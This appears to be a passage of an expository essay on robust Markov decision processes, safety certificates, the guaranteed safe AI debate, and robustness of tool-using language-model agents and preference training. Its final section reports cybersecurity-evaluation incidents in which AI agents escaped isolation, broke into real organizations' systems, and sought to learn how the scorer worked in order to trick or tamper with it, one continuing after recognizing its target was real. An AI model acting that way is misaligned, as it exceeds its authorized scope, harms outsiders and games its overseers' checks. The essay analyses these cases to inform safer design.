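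In a simulated car race with constraints on slow driving and driving at the edge of the track, Zhang and colleagues compared discount factors of 0.90 and 0.925 with a baseline of 0.95. The smaller factors satisfied the constraints under more changes in engine power, inertia and braking. Each result came from a mixture of 25 policies, from which the car drew one at the start of each run. The guarantee applies to the mixture, so a single policy may break the constraints. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, one with a 0.01 probability of falling and the other with 0.11. Its overall probability of falling meets a limit of 0.06, but half its runs have nearly twice the permitted risk.

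### When the theorem itself is wrong

Dynamic programming does not work for some uncertainty sets, such as a list of two kernels that each describe the whole environment. Researchers have used projected subgradient descent for these sets instead. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst kernel for the current policy, changes the action probabilities slightly to reduce the expected cost under that kernel, and adjusts them so they still add up to 1.

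Such a method can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be much better. Researchers tried to exclude this by proving a property called subgradient dominance. Let $J(\pi)$ be the worst-case expected cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. The property requires a constant $D$ such that, for every policy,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ D\,G(\pi)$$

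where $G(\pi)$ measures how much improvement the local slope of $J$ promises. When $G(\pi)$ is zero, the policy must be optimal, so the algorithm cannot get stuck anywhere else.

Wang and colleagues, and an earlier paper by Kitamura and colleagues, claimed to prove this for every closed and bounded uncertainty set, provided the starting distribution includes every state. An erratum to the earlier Kitamura paper acknowledged errors in both proofs. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the claim itself is false.

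Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two kernels, with $\gamma=0.9$. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always choosing the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. An algorithm that starts at the worse policy and takes small enough steps stays close to it forever. That policy has the same cost under both kernels, but reducing the cost under each requires conflicting changes, so any small change raises it under at least one.

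Kitamura and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Earlier results showed that evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard. With a finite list of kernels, evaluation is easy because a computer can try each kernel, but finding a nearly optimal policy is still NP-hard. At $\gamma=0.9$, this is true even if the permitted error is 3.6 and the highest possible cost is 10. For robust constrained MDPs, deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard, even with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set.

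The convergence claim does hold under either of two conditions, again with a starting distribution that includes every state. The first is that each policy has only one worst kernel, which is always true if only the costs are uncertain. The second is that one of a policy's worst kernels gives every action at least as high an expected cost as the policy's other worst kernels do, so these kernels cannot require conflicting changes to the policy. The second condition holds for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and the factor models of Goyal and Grand-Clement. Whether the claim holds for $s$-rectangular sets is still unknown, although dynamic programming can solve problems with such sets.

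Even the corrected theorem may be of little practical use. Its bound on the number of steps contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$. The algorithm may converge much faster than the bound implies, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The stuck policy's worst-case cost is 0.505, as evaluating it under both kernels confirms, but the claim that no policy does much better is false. Designers who believed that claim might accept an avoidable risk, or abandon a task that a better policy could do safely. A certificate should therefore state the bound on the chosen policy separately from any claim that the policy is optimal.

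### What neural networks lose

A trained network usually comes without a certificate, so engineers have to test its policy. Suppose they run the policy under 1,000 kernels and report the lowest average return. An untested kernel could be worse, so even with perfect measurements that return is an upper bound on the worst-case value, whereas a certificate requires a lower bound.

Zubia and colleagues' theorem is valid but does not certify a network. In their method, an agent called the guide learns in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and then keeps another agent safe while that agent learns the real task. According to the theorem, there is a distance $\delta$ such that if the guide meets its cost budget under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the simulator's, it will also meet the real budget under all dynamics in the target's uncertainty set. This requires a real budget at least as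 large as the simulator's and a mapping from real states to simulated ones that preserves expected costs.

In the proof, $\delta$ is the largest distance between the simulator and any kernel in the target's set, after the mapping. Nobody can calculate that distance during training because the target is unknown, so in practice Zubia and colleagues add random or adversarial disturbances to the guide's actions. Stronger disturbances should protect against larger shifts, but disturbance strength has a theoretical link to $\delta$ only in special cases, so they measure the effect by experiment. Guides trained this way tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some transfers had no violations at all. These results support the method, but they do not guarantee that any particular network is safe.

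The theorem also does not show that a useful safe policy exists. As Zubia and colleagues point out, doing nothing is safe in many environments, so a guide could meet its budget without helping the other agent learn.

### What people can audit

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a stated requirement, can recover some of the guarantees lost with neural networks. An interval MDP gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of every transition, and software can use these to compute the worst-case chance of reaching a goal or a hazard. Suilen and colleagues note that the established programs PRISM and Storm already implement robust dynamic programming.

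In a small example from PRISM lecture slides, a robot can try for its goal directly, with a success probability of at least 0.39, or keep trying to move to a neighbouring state, where the last step succeeds with a probability of at least 0.46. The first sweep of value iteration gives a guarantee of 0.39, and later sweeps raise it towards 0.46 as they account for the longer route. Another engineer can run the same model, get the same answer and question each of its probability intervals separately.

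The slides also list uses beyond hand-built models. Researchers have derived intervals from samples of turbulence to control a drone, and from samples of a neural network's decisions to analyse its worst-case behaviour. Researchers can therefore certify a policy after training it, if they can divide its environment into a manageable number of states and the sampled intervals are wide enough.

An auditor has to check whether the intervals' lower limits are zero, as well as how wide the intervals are. Suppose a robot can retry a step without limit, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the robot is certain to succeed eventually, but if $\varepsilon$ is zero, the guaranteed probability of success is also zero. PRISM's slides therefore assume that every transition is either possible throughout the set or impossible throughout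 it, and their method for learning intervals from data puts each lower limit slightly above zero. This assumption can change the guaranteed probability from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of attempts avoids the problem, because a small change in $\varepsilon$ then changes the guaranteed probability only slightly.

The guarantee also depends on whether probabilities may change during a run. In another example from the slides, a plan works only if an event with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 happens at one step and not at the next. If the probability is fixed but unknown, the plan succeeds at least 24 per cent of the time. If it can change between steps, the guarantee falls to 16 per cent, and an alternative that guarantees 20 per cent looks better.

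As with the uncertainty set, the best defence of certificates is that people can dispute their assumptions. Tests of an unverified policy also rest on assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. Its developers may conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million miles, but this assumes that other drivers will behave as they did in the test. If people drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, the conclusion may no longer hold. The evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test.

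This defence works only if someone checks the assumptions, and only for assumptions that appear in the model. The autonomous boat's model left out the thruster limit.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to advanced AI in general. In their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. A robust MDP with a limit on the probability of a fall has the same structure on a small scale.

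The verifier checks a system's outputs against the world model, so nobody has to understand how the system works internally. When part of the world is too complex to predict, such as human behaviour, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from no world model at all, through black-box simulators and models audited by experts, to models proved consistent with physical laws.

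They also give a simple rule for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps supports a confidence of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A long horizon makes small errors serious, as it does with losses outside an uncertainty set.

Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer that they work directly on what could go wrong. Dickson asks in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* where the real-world examples of such proofs are, and compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances. A commenter on Dickson's post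 replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be verifiable.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model may specify only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. If it does, a proof that covers every temperature below 50 holds for the real one. Ammann also suggests monitoring the system and falling back on a simpler controller if needed. The proof then only needs to show that the simpler controller could recover over the next few steps, which avoids the long horizons where small errors build up.

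Ammann also limits the claim, considering the approach suitable for electrical grids, supply chains and software security, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that the approach is important, but have such closed domains in mind when they call it feasible. He calls the agenda vaporware and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replies that the criticism is unfair less than a year after the proposal appeared, and that funded projects should provide tests.

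The main disagreement is whether a model can be broad enough to include the real world and narrow enough to yield a useful proof. A set that allows every fall probability from 0 to 1 contains the real one, but the guaranteed value of the crossing is then only −50. Ammann's temperature example works because there is a physical limit, and nobody in the exchange offers a comparable limit for how people respond to persuasion. Her narrower claim about well-understood systems is therefore much stronger than the case for guarantees on general-purpose AI.

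Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee, but a robust certificate holds only under certain conditions. A monitor tests one of those conditions, so it makes sense to use a monitor with the certificate. The name "guaranteed safe" is still a problem. A commenter who works on the agenda calls it a misnomer if the method is one imperfect layer of protection among several.

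### What a certificate should report

Arguments about models and proofs cannot settle whether certificates make people careless, because that is a question about behaviour. The claim that they create false confidence rests on argument rather than evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a historical comparison that suggests the opposite. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. But materials and inspection also improved, and engineers could check their theories against thousands of real bridges. A direct test would give teams the same policy with and without a certificate, then compare how many trials they run and where they are willing to deploy it.

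In the meantime, developers can make a certificate harder to misread by reporting its conditions alongside the result. For the crossing, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk of harm | At most 6.4% per crossing, or 96% for at least one fall in 50 |
| Certified return | At least 6.2 per crossing on average |
| Evidence for the set | 500 falls in 10,000 simulated crossings, at 95% confidence; no trials on the real floor |
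| Margin for error | The detour is better if the real fall probability exceeds 8.3% |
| Known omissions | Ice, dust and people under the gap |
| Reward | 10 for crossing and −50 for a fall, with the name of the person who approved it |
| Method | Exact minimum over the interval for this policy |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Seven or more falls in the first 50 real crossings |

If the real fall probability is inside the interval, the robot has at most about a 4 per cent chance of falling seven or more times in 50 crossings. If the real probability is 0.15, the chance is about 64 per cent. If seven falls would be unacceptable, the certificate would have to include an earlier warning sign, such as a slipping wheel.

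## Do the same arguments hold for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a payment service or a command line. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers treat the unreliability of these agents as a new problem, although roboticists have long studied it as the sim-to-real gap. For these agents, clean benchmarks and training tasks take the place of the simulator. Liu and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by the parts of an MDP. The table adds the hidden state as Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define it in *AgentRobustBench*, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues cite under its earlier title, *When Simulation Lies*.

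| Part of the model | In a tool-using agent | How deployment can differ |
|---|---|---|
| State | The user's intent, the code behind each tool and the condition of each service | Services fail or change out of the agent's sight |
| Observation | The request, the tool descriptions and earlier tool outputs | Typos, other languages, badly transcribed speech |
| Action | A call to a tool, with its arguments | Tools with duplicate names or overlapping functions |
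| Transition | What the call does and returns | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data |
| Reward | Whether the call was right, and what it cost | Fees and delays that training ignored |

Liu and colleagues give detailed figures only for observations, taken from an earlier study of tool calls in several languages. Switching requests from English to Chinese raised the error rate from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent for GPT-5 and from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a Chinese value where the software expected an English one. For actions, transitions and rewards, Liu and colleagues offer examples and cite other work, so their paper supports the mapping itself better than it supports the claim that all four gaps are large.

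### A benchmark for tool use

AgentRobustBench measures all four gaps. Zhou and colleagues altered 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways to produce 3,522 variants. They linked each type of alteration to a bug report from a widely used agent framework or to a published study. To test transitions, their software intercepts the agent's first tool call and returns an error, such as a timeout. The agent gets full credit if its next call is correct.

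The study tested 21 models, most with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the original tasks but were not reliably more robust. When the information about tool costs was misleading, for example, LoopTool's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 51 at 32 billion.

Zhou and colleagues also tried domain randomization. They started from ToolRL, a published recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model with a policy gradient method on about 4,000 clean examples. Their version, ToolRL-DR-Full, replaced these with altered examples that covered observations, actions and reward information. They left out tool failures because a fixed data set cannot respond to what the agent does. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under each kind of alteration.

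| Part altered | Typical loss across the 21 models | Loss with ToolRL | Loss with ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Under 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | 10 to 20 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward information | About 40 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition | About 30 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Accuracy across all the altered tasks rose from 40.4 to 46.3 per cent, with no loss on the original tasks. The "reward" alterations change only the names and descriptions of tools, not the scoring rule. They test whether an agent reads misleading information correctly, so the improvement does not show that randomization protects against a wrong reward.

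The gain under tool failures is more surprising, since training included no such failures. Part of the gain recovers performance that ordinary training had lost. Before any of this training, the model solved about 37 per cent of tasks after a tool failure. ToolRL lowered that to 32 per cent, and ToolRL-DR-Full raised it to 41 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to greater persistence. After a tool failure, the agent gave up without making another call 240 times, compared with 380 for ToolRL, but it made 462 wrong calls, compared with ToolRL's 428. Persistence helps in this benchmark because another attempt is always the right response. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes between failures that require a retry, failures that require a different tool, and failures with no workable solution. An agent should stop in the last case, but training that rewards only successful retries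 does not teach it to do so.

Training with real tool failures can also harm performance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools failed at random during training. A model with 3 billion parameters tolerated low failure rates, but a rate of 10 per cent made it clearly worse even when the tools worked. None of these methods computes a worst case, so none provides a certificate.

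### Which changes fit into a set?

Some tool failures would suit a robust MDP. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Let $g$ be the probability that it did, in which case sending the request again will charge the customer twice. With a reward of 10 for one payment and −50 for two, sending it again is worth $10-60g$, the same formula as for the crossing. Checking the account first avoids the risk but takes time, so it is worth 9. If the company estimates from its records that $g$ is about 1 per cent but could be up to 3 per cent, sending again is worth 9.4 on the best estimate and 8.2 in the worst case, so only the robust planner checks first.

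As with a robot's delayed commands, designers can add pending requests to the state and set a range for the waiting time. If a tool's interface may change, designers can list the versions the agent might encounter and give each its own kernel.

Even these sets are harder to choose when failures share a cause. Suppose two search tools each fail up to 10 per cent of the time, and the agent tries the second when the first fails. If the failures are independent, the tools fail together at most 1 per cent of the time. If both run on the same cloud service, one outage can stop both, so they may fail together 10 per cent of the time. The set then has to include the case where the second tool always fails after the first, unless the state records the outage.

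A web page or the output of a program is much harder to cover. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an output of just 100 tokens can take about $10^{470}$ forms. A formula can still define a ball around a distribution over all of them, but the usual balls are a poor fit:

- A total variation ball of radius 0.01 lets the adversary give a 1 per cent probability to the most harmful text that anyone could write. If that text could follow any tool call, it lowers the value of every call alike, as in a contamination set that allows jumps to any state.
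- A KL ball depends on how likely the nominal model considers the text. If a simulator gives a harmful output a probability of $10^{-50}$, covering an increase to 1 per cent requires a radius of about 1.1. A ball that large also lets an ordinary failure rate of 5 per cent rise to nearly 60 per cent.

Planners can avoid the problem by excluding such outputs from the uncertainty set. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), for example, defines its uncertainty set using total variation but leaves out every next state that has zero probability under the nominal model. This makes sense if the designers know all the possible next states, but nobody can list everything a web page might contain.

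Designers could instead group outputs into a few categories, such as "paid", "declined" and "no answer". This works for a payment service that returns one of a few codes. It works less well for a web page, because the language model reads the full text. Two pages in the category "loaded successfully" can lead it to act in opposite ways if one of them contains instructions. A robust MDP also needs a list of states and actions in advance, but an agent that writes and installs software creates new states and tools as it works.

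### Robust training on preferences

Changes in what users want are easier to express as an uncertainty set, because developers already collect preferences as data. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. If users' preferences differ from those in the data, the model may learn to give answers that those users dislike.

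Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train for the worst distribution of examples near the one in the data:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,Q_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,\ell)\sim Q}\big[\text{loss}_\theta(x,y_1,y_2,\ell)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\ell$ is the label. $Q_0$ is the distribution of the training data and $\rho$ is the radius. The KLDPO algorithm approximates the worst case by weighting each example in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$, so examples with a higher loss get more weight. At $\tau=0.1$, one of the paper's settings, an example whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times as much weight. A second algorithm, WDPO, uses Wasserstein distance and penalizes a loss that changes sharply when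 the example changes slightly.

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the preferences towards anger. DPO did best when the preferences stayed close to those in training, but its performance fell sharply as they shifted. KLDPO and WDPO remained stable.

They also trained three Llama models and tested them on general benchmarks. With KLDPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.75 on instruction following and from 0.03 to 0.22 on mathematics, but fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on multistep reasoning. These benchmarks measure ability, so they are weaker evidence about preference shift than the GPT-2 test. In both experiments, the labels came from automated scoring models instead of people.

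Robustness may also require more data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in the learned parameters, and the part of the bound that depends on the number of examples, $n$, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for the robust methods and $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving that part therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

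Later methods use more specific uncertainty sets. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) concentrates the worst case on the examples most relevant to human preferences. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) set separate limits on changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group and the preference labels. They report that their method matches or beats earlier robust methods under several kinds of shift.

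None of these sets contains transition kernels, which would describe what happens after the model acts. The prompts correspond to starting states, and the labels give information about the reward, so the sets are closer to the reward sets discussed earlier. Jian and Yang even keep the distribution of candidate responses fixed, since the responses are already in the data set.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent can either delete a folder or ask first. A preference set varies how many users would rather not be asked. A transition set varies the chance that the folder has no backup. If the labellers all assumed a backup existed, their labels will favour deletion. A preference set wide enough to reverse those labels could also reverse many correct ones.

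### When agents acted on real systems

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents from two AI companies gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which the test instructions told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

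Neither company analyses its incidents in terms of uncertainty sets, so dividing the causes into wrong dynamics, a wrong objective and a failure to respect the agent's authorized scope is an inference. In Anthropic's case, wrong dynamics were an important part of the problem, because the instructions described a world in which the agent's actions could not reach outsiders. A transition set would have needed to include kernels in which those actions reached a real organization, and states in which that organization was harmed.

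Those additions would not have been enough. The task was to find a hidden piece of information, and if the reward includes no penalty for harming outsiders, the worst kernel for the agent is one in which the information is hard to find. Suppose success scores 10 and harming a real organization scores −5,000. Attacking a target then has a lower expected reward than doing nothing if the chance that the target is real exceeds about 0.2 per cent. A planner can account for that risk only if the uncertainty set includes real targets and the reward penalizes harming them.

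The instructions also placed no limits on where the agents could look, and Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But one of the three models continued after recognizing that its target was real, so a false belief about the dynamics does not fully explain the incidents.

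OpenAI's incident looks more like a failure of objective and scope. OpenAI lists reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the evaluation organization METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. A more accurate model of the dynamics could have made them better at this. The designers of the isolation also had a wrong model of the dynamics, which left out security flaws that nobody yet knew about.

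The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. AgentRobustBench could not measure whether this training works, because it gives no credit for stopping.
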